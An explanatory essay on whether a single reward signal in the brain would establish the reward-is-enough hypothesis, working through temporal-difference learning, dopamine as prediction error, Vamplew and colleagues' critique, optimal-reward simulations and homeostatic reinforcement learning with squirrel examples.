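# Would a single reward signal in the brain show that reward is enough for intelligence?

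## What does the reward-is-enough hypothesis say, and what is a reward signal?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that perception, memory, language, social skill and the other abilities people associate with intelligence all serve one end, which is to gain as much reward as possible. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reward is enough* and meant it to cover animals and people as well as machines. The hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies learning by trial, error and reward. All four researchers worked at the AI company DeepMind, and one of them, Richard Sutton, had helped to found the field.

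Neuroscience bears on Silver and colleagues' claim about animals because nerve cells that release dopamine send a signal that closely resembles a quantity in reinforcement learning theory. That resemblance could be taken as evidence for the hypothesis. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to the hypothesis by arguing that a reward consisting of one number cannot account for all of natural intelligence. They said that evolution optimises only for reproductive fitness, but the animals it has produced pursue many objectives, such as food, water and social contact, which cannot be reduced to one. The dispute uses few technical terms, and Silver and colleagues' example of a squirrel looking for nuts is enough to introduce them.

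### Agent, reward and value

Reinforcement learning divides the squirrel's situation into an *agent*, which makes the decisions, and an *environment*, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part of the squirrel, its brain, as the agent. Its paws and stomach belong to the environment, along with the trees.

At each time step the environment is in some *state*. For example, the squirrel may be standing over a buried nut with a rival two trees away. The squirrel takes an *action*, such as digging, climbing or keeping still. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A real squirrel perceives only part of the state, so Silver and colleagues define the agent more generally, as a system that picks its next action based on its whole history of observations and actions. The arithmetic below needs only the simpler version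 with states.

Each new observation comes with a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number that goes with eating the nut, not the nut itself, as it would be in everyday speech. The nut is an object in the environment. A *reward signal* is whatever supplies the number at each step, as a running measure of progress towards a goal. Silver and colleagues suggest satiation, which they define as negative hunger, as the squirrel's reward signal.

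The agent's aim is a large total over time, called the *return*, and not the largest reward available now. Most versions of the theory give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a nut worth 10 counts for 10 if the squirrel eats it now, 9 if it waits one step, and 8.1 if it waits two. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of the discount. An animal may care more about the near future. Or there may be a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the situation ends at each step, for example because a hawk arrives, so a later reward is weighted by the chance that the animal is still there to eat it. Or the discount may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy.

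The *value* of a state is the return the squirrel can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Value and reward often differ. Bare ground above a buried nut has a high value even though it gives no reward. When the squirrel swallows the last nut of the winter, it gets a reward but enters a state of low value.

### The prediction error

A squirrel is not born knowing the value of every patch of ground, so it has to learn. The classic method in the theory is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988. It rests on the fact that correct values have to agree with one another: the value of a state must equal the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the state after it. When an agent's estimates break this rule, the size of the gap is the error:

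δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here V is the agent's current estimate of value, and δ (delta) is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, the standard mathematical form of the *reward prediction error*. A positive δ means things turned out better than estimated, and a negative δ means they turned out worse. After each step, the agent adds a fraction of δ to V(state).

Suppose the squirrel wanders through the wood, finds a forked branch that marks one of its hiding places, digs there, and eats a nut worth 10. Let γ be 0.9 and all the estimates start at zero. The first time, the error is zero until the nut appears, when δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If the squirrel corrects its estimates by half of each error, the value of digging rises to 5. The second time, the nut produces an error of only 5, and the step from branch to digging, which produced no error before, now produces one of 0.9 × 5 −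 0 = 4.5. The error has begun to shift from the nut to the earlier events that predict it.

After many repetitions, the estimated values settle at 10 for digging and 9 for the forked branch. The value of wandering stays close to zero because most wandering leads to no branch.

| Step | δ on the first find | δ after learning | δ after learning, nut stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wandering to the branch | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
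| From the branch to digging | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| From digging to the nut | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The estimate of 10 cancels the reward of 10, so a fully predicted nut produces no error. The reward is still 10, and the squirrel is as well fed as it was on the first day. Someone who recorded δ and mistook it for r would conclude that an experienced squirrel gets no reward from nuts.

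### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that an agent's intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted in Vamplew and colleagues). To keep its hunger down in a real wood, they argue, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that would steal the nuts. It therefore needs perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence, and there is no need to suppose a separate goal behind each.

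The hypothesis contrasts with a long-standing habit in AI research of giving each ability its own problem, such as labelling objects for vision or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think that a specialised goal describes what an ability does but not why an animal would have it. For example, an animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs because it could be eaten if it mistakes a crocodile for a log. They also point to Go, where earlier researchers worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining the results. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received a reward of zero until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it learned to play the parts of the game as a coherent whole.

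Silver and colleagues expect the abilities to appear as by-products of pursuing one of many possible rewards, even a dull one, provided that the environment is rich enough. An agent that received +1 for each round pebble might end up studying tides, making tools, persuading people to help and founding a pebble company. They say explicitly that they intend something much stronger than the trivial claim that, for any behaviour, someone can devise a reward for exactly that behaviour, such as a point for every correctly named object. Their argument depends mostly on the environment, because a caged squirrel with a full food hopper could keep its hunger near zero with hardly any of the abilities on the list.

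Sutton had already made a different claim in 2004, the *reward hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). This is a claim about expressing goals as numbers, and it is true only for preferences that meet certain conditions, which Bowling and colleagues set out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

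Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two hypotheses, and either could be true without the other. If justice and mercy could not be measured on a single scale, so that some human goals could not be expressed as reward, the reward hypothesis would be false. Reward-is-enough could still be true, because a squirrel that pursued only satiation might still develop every ability it needs to live in the wood. If instead every goal could be expressed as reward, but no amount of reward-seeking would ever produce language, the reward hypothesis would be true and reward-is-enough would be false.

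Silver and colleagues also conjecture that an AI built as a powerful reinforcement learner and placed in a complex environment would in practice arrive at general intelligence. This conjecture is about one method, learning from experience, whereas they describe the main hypothesis as agnostic about how the agent works inside. They don't guarantee how much experience such a learner would need, and they concede that one can construct artificial environments in which it would fail. If learning from reward proved hopelessly slow, that would count against the conjecture, but the main hypothesis could be true, because the abilities of squirrels might still serve reward.

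Sutton made a similar distinction a few months after the paper came out, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). His interviewer, the psychologist Stephen José Hanson, objected that there was little in the paper about the internal models with which animals represent the world. Sutton answered that such models had no place in it because it was about the problem, not methods of solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He added that an agent needs a model in order to get reward. A squirrel, for example, may well need a map of its wood and some grasp of what its rivals are doing. On Sutton's view, it still needs that knowledge, and reward is the reason for having it. The title therefore makes a more modest claim than it seems to. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides on the paper, offers "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better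 title.

### One number, for animals as well as machines

Silver and colleagues define a reward as "a special scalar observation", meaning a single number, which the agent receives at every time step. The sentence that states their hypothesis does not contain the word "scalar", so Vamplew and colleagues confirmed that they meant a scalar reward before criticizing the idea. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have several goals, but say that one number can represent a weighted combination of them. Suppose a nut relieves 4 units of the squirrel's hunger and a drink relieves 3 units of its thirst. If thirst counts double, the nut scores 4 and the drink scores 6, so the squirrel should drink. A *vector reward* would keep the two needs separate, as (4, 0) for the nut and (0, 3) for the drink, and leave the weighting for later.

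When Hanson suggested that rewards have many dimensions, Sutton agreed that they might. But he said that he loved the simplicity of a single number and would keep it as his null hypothesis for as long as he could, meaning that he would assume it until evidence forced him to give it up.

The hypothesis also covers biology. From the abstract onwards, Silver and colleagues write of "natural and artificial intelligence", and they propose that different rewards in different environments account for echolocation in bats, whale song, tool use in chimpanzees and human general intelligence. They do not commit to one reward for a given animal. The squirrel's reward is satiation on one page, but elsewhere it might be survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success. They regard this as harmless because all of these rewards would require much the same abilities in the same environment. It is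 less convenient for neuroscientists, because it leaves open what a reward signal in the brain would represent.

### From behaviour to the brain

Read strictly, the hypothesis does not require a reward signal in the brain, because the phrase "can be understood as" is about how to explain intelligence. A squirrel could behave as if it were maximising satiation without having any nerve cell that signals satiation, much as a thrown stone follows a parabola without calculating one.

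One reason people still look for the signal is that reinforcement learning defines a reward as a number the agent *receives* at every step. If the squirrel's brain is literally an agent of this kind, some process in its body or brain has to deliver that number. If no process does, "reward" is only an observer's summary of what the squirrel tends to do.

Silver and colleagues also encourage the search for a reward signal in the brain. After arguing that maximising reward describes the problem well, they turn to methods of solving it and write that one "might then expect to find such methods in natural intelligence". They later say that natural selection, with reproductive success as its reward, may explain the brain a baby is born with, while trial-and-error learning, driven by an internal reward signal, may explain how that brain becomes an adult's. Such a signal would be physical, so neuroscientists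 could hope to record it.

One candidate for a single reward signal in the brain comes from dopamine neurons, the nerve cells that release the chemical dopamine. In mammals, most of them lie in two clusters in the midbrain. Their fibres branch so widely that a single cell makes roughly half a million contacts in other parts of the brain, many of them in regions involved in movement, learning and decisions. Jensen describes how recordings from these cells in the 1990s showed the pattern that temporal-difference learning predicts, with the response moving from the reward back to the cue that signals it. Schultz, whose laboratory made those recordings, writes in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015) that dopamine neurons emit "a global reward signal" to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, and to the frontal cortex. Someone with the scalar theory in mind would hope to see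 a single number sent this widely.

Dopamine matches δ, however, not r. Sutton corrected Hanson on this point: "dopamine is not a reward, dopamine is the TD-error". So even if every dopamine neuron behaved as the theory predicts, the reward would still have to enter the calculation from somewhere else, and it could come from one source or many.

In the same interview, Sutton appealed to the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three questions about a system: what it computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry out the algorithm. Sutton places reinforcement learning's account of goals under the first question. Recordings from neurons bear most directly on the other two. They can make an account of goals more or less plausible, but only with further assumptions about how a brain with those goals would have to be built.

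In the 2018 edition of their textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto thought it unlikely that an animal's brain contains a unitary master reward signal. They advised readers to treat r, the reward in their equations, as an abstraction that summarizes the combined effect of many neural signals from many brain systems that assess how rewarding or punishing a sensation or situation is. The reward-is-enough paper, which Sutton co-wrote, appeared three years later. Sutton would therefore expect a brain to have no single reward signal, and he would have little reason to count that against the hypothesis.

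## Why would one reward signal in the brain not establish the hypothesis?

Sutton did not expect neuroscientists to find a master reward signal. Vamplew and colleagues considered what would follow if they found one anyway, and concluded that it would not establish the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They give the reason in half a sentence: such a signal is "properly thought of as hard-coded to achieve multiple objectives". The reason depends on what they say elsewhere about evolution. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

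1. A defender of scalar reward might point to one neurotransmitter, or one brain region, that combines all of an animal's objectives.
2. Evolution optimises only for reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces have many innate objectives, such as eating, drinking and social contact.
3. If one signal in the brain did combine these objectives, evolution would have hard-coded it to achieve all of them.
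4. A signal hard-coded to achieve many objectives does not show that the animal has a single objective.
5. Therefore, finding such a signal would not establish that intelligence serves the maximisation of a scalar reward.

Vamplew and colleagues do not state the fourth step, but the conclusion depends on it. Without it, a defender could reply that one signal with many uses is still one reward, and that this is all Silver and colleagues had in mind. The conclusion is only that a single reward signal in the brain would not establish the hypothesis, which could still be true.

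### One objective for evolution, many for the animal

Vamplew and colleagues distinguish the process that produced an animal's brain from how the brain works. Evolution produces genes, and the genes build an animal with inborn capacities for learning about the world and dealing with it, which Vamplew and colleagues call an intellectual phenotype.

Those capacities need not include any representation of reproduction as a goal. On this account, a squirrel mates because sex is rewarding and stays with its young because contact with them is rewarding, and both behaviours lead to more squirrels. Food, water and sex are what behavioural psychologists call *primary reinforcers*, things an animal finds rewarding without having to learn to, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that reproduction itself is not one.

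They say that human beings have multiple objectives at "at least five distinct levels of analysis", and they describe objectives or signals of these kinds:

| Level | Objectives or signals |
|---|---|
| Bodily regulation | Signals for particular nutrients, with several for salt alone |
| Behaviour | Relief of hunger and thirst, sexual satisfaction |
| Psychology | Moral aims such as equality, avoiding harm and group loyalty; life values such as security, benevolence and autonomy |
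| Brain chemistry | Dopamine in learning; oxytocin and serotonin in pleasure, attachment and motivation |
| Brain regions | Values that depend on the state of the body, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal |
| Whole brain | Separate learning signals for basic goals, for carrying out movements, and for tasks in which the brain can compare its output with a correct answer |

Vamplew and colleagues conclude that even one nutrient, such as salt, involves several objectives. Taste receptors respond to salt in the mouth, other sensors inside the body detect that the animal has swallowed it, and detectors in the bloodstream track how concentrated the blood is. Together these signals determine how much the animal values salt at a given moment, and Vamplew and colleagues treat each one as a proxy objective.

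That way of counting is questionable. A driver who watches both the speedometer and the road signs may have only one aim, to keep to the speed limit. Similarly, the three salt signals could all serve to keep one quantity in a healthy range. The salt example still shows that we can't tell how many objectives a body has by counting its signals. The argument about a single brain signal relies on the same point, except that there one signal would serve many objectives.

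### What it means to hard-code a reward

Vamplew and colleagues do not define "hard-coded", but research on the origin of rewards gives the word a fairly exact meaning. An engineer who builds a reinforcement learner also writes its *reward function*, the rule that assigns a number to each situation. Animals have no engineer, so evolution must have given them some preferences, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises the possibility that these preferences rest on setpoints, the levels at which the body tries to keep things like its temperature, and that the setpoints come from evolution.

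Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, say that evolution "hard-wired" an animal's primary rewards because they mattered for reproductive success. In their model, rewards come from a critic, which is inside the animal's body but outside the part that learns and makes decisions. Learning changes the animal's estimates of value but not the rule by which the critic issues rewards. For example, a squirrel learns that a forked branch leads to a nut, but it doesn't have to learn that eating the nut is rewarding.

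Singh and colleagues then asked which reward function evolution ought to favour. This is the *optimal reward problem*. It involves a particular learner, a set of reward functions that the learner could have, and a range of environments into which it might be born. It also involves a fitness function F, which gives one score to the learner's whole life. If h is the history of a life spent learning with reward function r, the optimal reward function is

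r* = the r that makes the average of F(h) as large as possible,

where the average covers all the environments and all the ways a life in them might go. Fitness is the score for a whole life, whereas reward guides the learner from step to step. One of the available options is to reward the learner for fitness itself, so the best reward function can never do worse than that one, and it may do better.

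Satinder Singh later co-wrote "Reward is enough", which cites this earlier work in a footnote and acknowledges there that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves. Vamplew and colleagues also cite the work, so neither side disputes that evolution could have one objective and give an animal a reward for something else.

### A squirrel that needs a reason to drink

A small example shows how the best reward can differ from the designer's aim. Suppose a designer cares only about how many nuts a squirrel eats. At each step the squirrel can eat, drink, rest or climb, but it cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, it can eat three nuts before it gets thirsty again. The squirrel is short-sighted, so it always takes the action with the largest immediate reward and breaks ties at random.

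If the designer gives a reward of 1 per nut and nothing else, a thirsty squirrel gets no reward whatever it does. It chooses at random among four actions, so it takes four steps on average to drink, and then it spends three steps eating. It therefore averages three nuts every seven steps.

Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each drink. A thirsty squirrel drinks at once, because 0.1 is better than zero. A squirrel that is not thirsty still eats, because a nut brings 1. The squirrel now eats three nuts every four steps, the most possible under these rules. If the designer sets the reward for a drink too high, at 2, the squirrel drinks at every step and never eats.

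| Reward for a nut | Reward for a drink | Nuts eaten in 84 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 36 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 63 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

The designer has the same aim in every row, and that aim doesn't include water. Yet the best of the three reward functions gives reward for water as well as nuts. The squirrel receives one number at each step, and the designer has hard-coded that number to serve two needs.

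The extra reward helps only because the squirrel is short-sighted. If it could look two steps ahead, it would see that a drink leads to a nut, and it would eat 63 nuts with no reward for drinking.

### The same effect in simulations

Singh and colleagues found this pattern with a learner that had to discover everything by trial and error. Their simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added one point to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned in about ten steps on average. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, all of which gave the agent a single number that depended on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one was this:

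| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A meal removed hunger for only one step, so the agent was hungry nearly all the time and the top row mattered most. In that row, the best reward function gave the agent 0.04 less reward when it was thirsty than when it was not. Every reward function that did better than the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The size of the penalty had to be about right, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

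The experiment also shows how the roles of evolution and learning differ. Water was useful in every environment, so evolution could build in a reward for it. The location of the water varied from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn it.

The effect can be much larger. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), put a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of a different one. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it. It also planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it ignored which corridors it had just found empty.

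Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average. They expected food where they had found it before and got stuck. Birds that moved at random ate about 61. Fitness depended only on worms eaten, but the best reward function gave a small weight to eating (0.147) and a large one to actions the bird had not taken recently (0.989). Birds with this reward ate about 409 worms.

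In another experiment in the same paper, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step life. The best reward function made it worthwhile to open boxes even when they were empty, so the agent had already learned where they were and how to open them by the time the food arrived. Singh and colleagues compare this to play in young animals.

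Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the learner's limitations explain such results. They used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm, and they varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan behaved randomly whatever its reward. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could reach the worm from anywhere, and a reward for worms alone was the best possible. For birds between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped, in some cases as much as letting the bird plan two more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never need a reward different from its designer's aim.

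Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent that completely understood the world would do best simply to maximise its expected number of descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, so they do better by valuing food and sex directly. This could explain why evolution, with its one objective, would produce animals that have many.

The simulations make this account plausible but don't show that it is true of any animal. Singh and colleagues say that their framework is not a theory of biological learning. They chose the fitness score and the features the reward could depend on, then searched for good reward functions by simulating lives and comparing the scores. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a more lifelike set-up, in which agents inherit reward functions from their parents, pass mutated copies to their children,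 and die of hunger or old age.

In the experiments by Singh and Sorg, the reward function also produced a single number at each step, whatever mixture of food, water and novelty it was based on. The experiments therefore support the idea that a process with one objective can build a signal that serves several needs. The unstated step in Vamplew and colleagues' argument requires that signal to be something other than a scalar reward, and the experiments don't show this.

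### No such signal, or no help from one?

Vamplew and colleagues claim that the brain has no signal that combines all of an animal's objectives, and that such a signal would not establish the hypothesis even if it existed. They make both claims in the same passage of their 2021 preprint, under the heading that there is no plausible single objective function in the brain's chemistry or anatomy. The 2022 journal version keeps the heading and both claims, but the first claim is weaker.

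The preprint sets dopamine aside because it signals reward prediction error, a role the preprint calls "distinct from a global reward signal". It also considers other chemicals, such as oxytocin and serotonin, and says that none "could plausibly represent a universal reward signal". The preprint therefore grants a single signal only for the sake of argument.

The journal version omits both of those statements. It gives dopamine release, which indicates reward prediction error, as an example of the mechanism that a defender might identify. It also allows that oxytocin and serotonin may ultimately depend on the dopamine system "for motivational power", but still treats their presence as a sign that evolution hard-coded a variety of objectives. Because it comes closer to admitting that the brain might have a single reward signal, it relies more on the claim that such a signal would not help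 the defender.

Dopamine is an awkward example here, since a prediction error is not a reward. Both versions instead use dopamine to argue that a single chemical can drive learning in many domains without making the animal single-minded. The journal version adds that dopamine seems to play a part in learning in the brain areas that handle sight, hearing, smell and taste.

Two other arguments against the existence of a single signal appear in both versions. First, Vamplew and colleagues argue that one reward signal could not combine objectives with very different time scales, since pain calls for an immediate response whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agent handled two needs with one number, but those needs returned within a few steps of each other, so it does not test this argument. Second, Vamplew and colleagues accept that the ventromedial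 prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may hold something like a *common currency*, a single scale for comparing unlike goods. They object that the exchange rate keeps changing, because food gains value with hunger and water with thirst.

Brain recordings could show that Vamplew and colleagues are wrong about whether a single reward signal exists, but not that such a signal would establish the hypothesis. To defend that second claim, someone would have to argue that a signal that evolved to serve the needs for food, water and company is still one reward.

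## Can one signal that serves many needs still be a single reward?

If a squirrel's brain combined hunger, thirst and pain into one number and learned from it, the squirrel would be learning from a scalar reward, regardless of what went into it. This is the main objection to the argument by Vamplew and colleagues, and it applies to their unstated fourth step, that a signal hard-coded to achieve many objectives does not show that the animal has a single objective.

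"Single objective" can mean that the animal wants only one kind of thing, such as food, or that its learning system maximises only one quantity. The nutrients, social bonds and moral aims that Vamplew and colleagues list are evidence that animals want many kinds of things. Silver and colleagues' argument requires only that the system maximise one quantity, which may be a weighted combination, like the number used to reward the short-sighted squirrel for both nuts and drinks.

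When the combination is a sum with fixed weights, it is equivalent to an ordinary reward. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) credits Skalse and Abate with showing that such a problem can always be rewritten as a standard one with a single reward function. If all the objectives have the same discount factor, the result is the same whether the squirrel weights each mouthful as it comes or weights the totals for food and water at the end.

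A learner can also keep its objectives separate and combine them only when it chooses an action. Ben Smith, who co-wrote "Scalar reward is not enough", describes several ways of combining objectives in a post with two colleagues (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*). A reader asked whether these were all just single-objective learning "with a more complicated objective". The answer depends on when the objectives are combined. A squirrel that learned separate values for food and water would be using a vector reward, even if it added the two together before acting. But in the brain signal that Vamplew and colleagues imagine, the objectives are already combined, so a squirrel that learned from it would be using a scalar reward.

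*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* rejects Sutton's reward hypothesis, partly because the body has limits that are fatal to cross and that a reward may be unable to express. It still grants that "multiplicity alone does not defeat the reward hypothesis".

Fixed weights are a poor model of an animal, though. A squirrel that always counted water double would keep drinking long after it stopped being thirsty. A realistic combined signal has to change with the state of the body, and neuroscientists have a theory of how it could.

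### A reward computed from bodily needs

The theory is *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, named after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, based it on an idea from the 1940s, Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce their drives. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give a more recent account. The reward is calculated in four steps:

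1. The *internal state* H is a list of bodily quantities, such as blood sugar, temperature and the concentration of the blood.
2. The *setpoint* H* is the list of ideal levels for those quantities.
3. The *drive* D is a single number that measures how far the internal state is from the setpoint.
4. The reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive.

In symbols, with h₁, h₂ and so on for the separate quantities,

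D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

r = D(before) − D(after)

The exponents m and n determine how heavily large deviations count. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the current state to the setpoint.

Suppose a squirrel is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water. Its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of food would reduce the drive to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, which gives a reward of about 0.76. One unit of water would reduce it to √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47, a reward of about 0.53. The squirrel gains more by eating. If it is instead 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, the two rewards swap and it gains more by drinking.

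| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.77 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the third row, severe thirst makes food less rewarding, although the squirrel is as hungry as in the first row. In the last row, the squirrel needs nothing, so eating or drinking moves it away from the setpoint and the reward is negative.

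Under the Euclidean drive, a squirrel that isn't thirsty at all earns a reward of 1 for a unit of food whether its food deficit is 2 or 20, which is unrealistic. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by making n larger than m, and m larger than 1, so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal even when it has no other need.

The reward then enters the prediction error as r, as usual, and the learning rule is the same whichever need the reward came from. However, the squirrel's value estimates have to depend on the state of its body as well as its surroundings, so having a nut in front of it while starving is a different state from having one there while full.

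### Many needs, one total

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal with this reward keeps its body as stable as it can. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The squirrel can't change D₀, because that is where it starts. If γ is less than 1, it can increase the return only by making the last bracket smaller, which is the discounted total of all later deviations from the setpoint. So the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward also keeps discounted deviation lowest. The proof covers every path that ends at the setpoint.

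As an illustration, take the squirrel with deficits of 4 and 3. Suppose one meal ends its hunger, one long drink ends its thirst, and neither need grows in the meantime. With γ = 0.9, three possible plans compare like this:

| Plan | Drive over time | Discounted deviation | Return | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | 5, 3, 0 | 3.00 | 4.70 | 5 |
| Drink, then eat | 5, 4, 0 | 4.00 | 4.60 | 5 |
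| Rest for two steps, eat, then drink | 5, 5, 5, 3, 0 | 11.93 | 3.81 | 5 |

The last column shows why γ has to be less than 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last, however long the squirrel stays hungry in between. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may be why animals discount the future.

Someone watching this squirrel could say that it has two objectives, food and water, or one, to keep its total deviation low. Both descriptions fit everything it does. Keramati and Gutkin also propose that evolution sets m, n and the setpoint. If so, the drive function is what Vamplew and colleagues call a signal "hard-coded to achieve multiple objectives", and it produces a scalar reward.

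### Exchange rates that change

The drive function offers an answer to Vamplew and colleagues' objection that the exchange rate between needs keeps changing. In the example, a unit of food earns about 1.4 times as much reward as a unit of water when the squirrel is hungrier, and about 0.7 times as much when it is thirstier. The exchange rate halves because the squirrel's body has changed, while the drive function stays the same. Juechems and Summerfield illustrate the same reversal in *Where does value come from?* with an agent that prefers water to an equal amount of food because it is more thirsty than hungry.

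*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes an earlier model, by Konidaris and Barto, that gives the weights a more direct role. The reward is a sum of drives, and each drive has a weight that rises or falls with its current priority. This reward is also one number at each step.

If this answer lets a defender of scalar reward explain any change in an animal's preferences as a change in its state, no change in preferences could count against scalar reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem by restricting which changes can occur. It predicts that a growing need makes whatever relieves it more rewarding and makes unrelated rewards less rewarding. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives the second effect for a continuous-time version of the theory.

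Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments that fit both parts of the pattern. Rats work harder for food the longer they have been deprived of it. Calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Models in which the reward for food depends only on hunger can explain the first finding but not the other two. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of m and n to make the theory produce these effects, so the findings support it less than a successful prediction would.

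They also propose a riskier test. If an animal is slightly short of something, reward should rise with portion size until the portion meets the need, and then fall. With a food deficit of 2 and no thirst, the Euclidean drive gives a reward of 2 for a portion of 2, 0 for a portion of 4 and −1 for a portion of 5. In simpler models, reward is hunger multiplied by portion size, so it should keep rising.

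### Pain now, hunger later

Vamplew and colleagues objected that pain is urgent, whereas hunger can wait. Keramati and Gutkin do not model pain, but their drive function could include tissue damage as another bodily quantity with a setpoint of zero. Suppose the squirrel has a food deficit of 4 and a thorn in its paw that counts as a deviation of 12. The drive is about 12.65. Pulling out the thorn gives a reward of 8.65 and eating a unit of food gives 0.28, so the squirrel should remove the thorn first. After that, the same food gives a reward of 1. If the squirrel were starving, with a food deficit of 30, and had only a scratch that counted as 2, food would give about 1 and relief from the scratch about 0.07. The more urgent need takes priority because it contributes more to the drive, so no separate signal is necessary.

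Mice seem to weigh pain against other needs. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports on a group of brainstem neurons that stay active during lasting pain. These neurons also integrate information about hunger, thirst and fear, which lets circuits for more urgent needs turn the pain signal down. Pain can also suppress feeding. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated pain-responsive neurons in mice, which then ate less often and were less willing to work for food. These experiments show that a brain can compare needs with different time scales, but not that it uses one reward signal to do so, since the needs might compete in several places.

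The theory also has to account for the delay between eating and its benefits, since digestion takes hours. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate at once how far a mouthful will reduce the drive. They point to a 1969 experiment by McFarland, who trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water. He then stopped the green key from delivering water and introduced a yellow one. For some birds the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they soon switched to it and pecked until they had drunk enough. For the others it delivered the same amount directly into the stomach, and they never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst. In the theory, water that a bird can't taste produces no estimate and therefore no reward.

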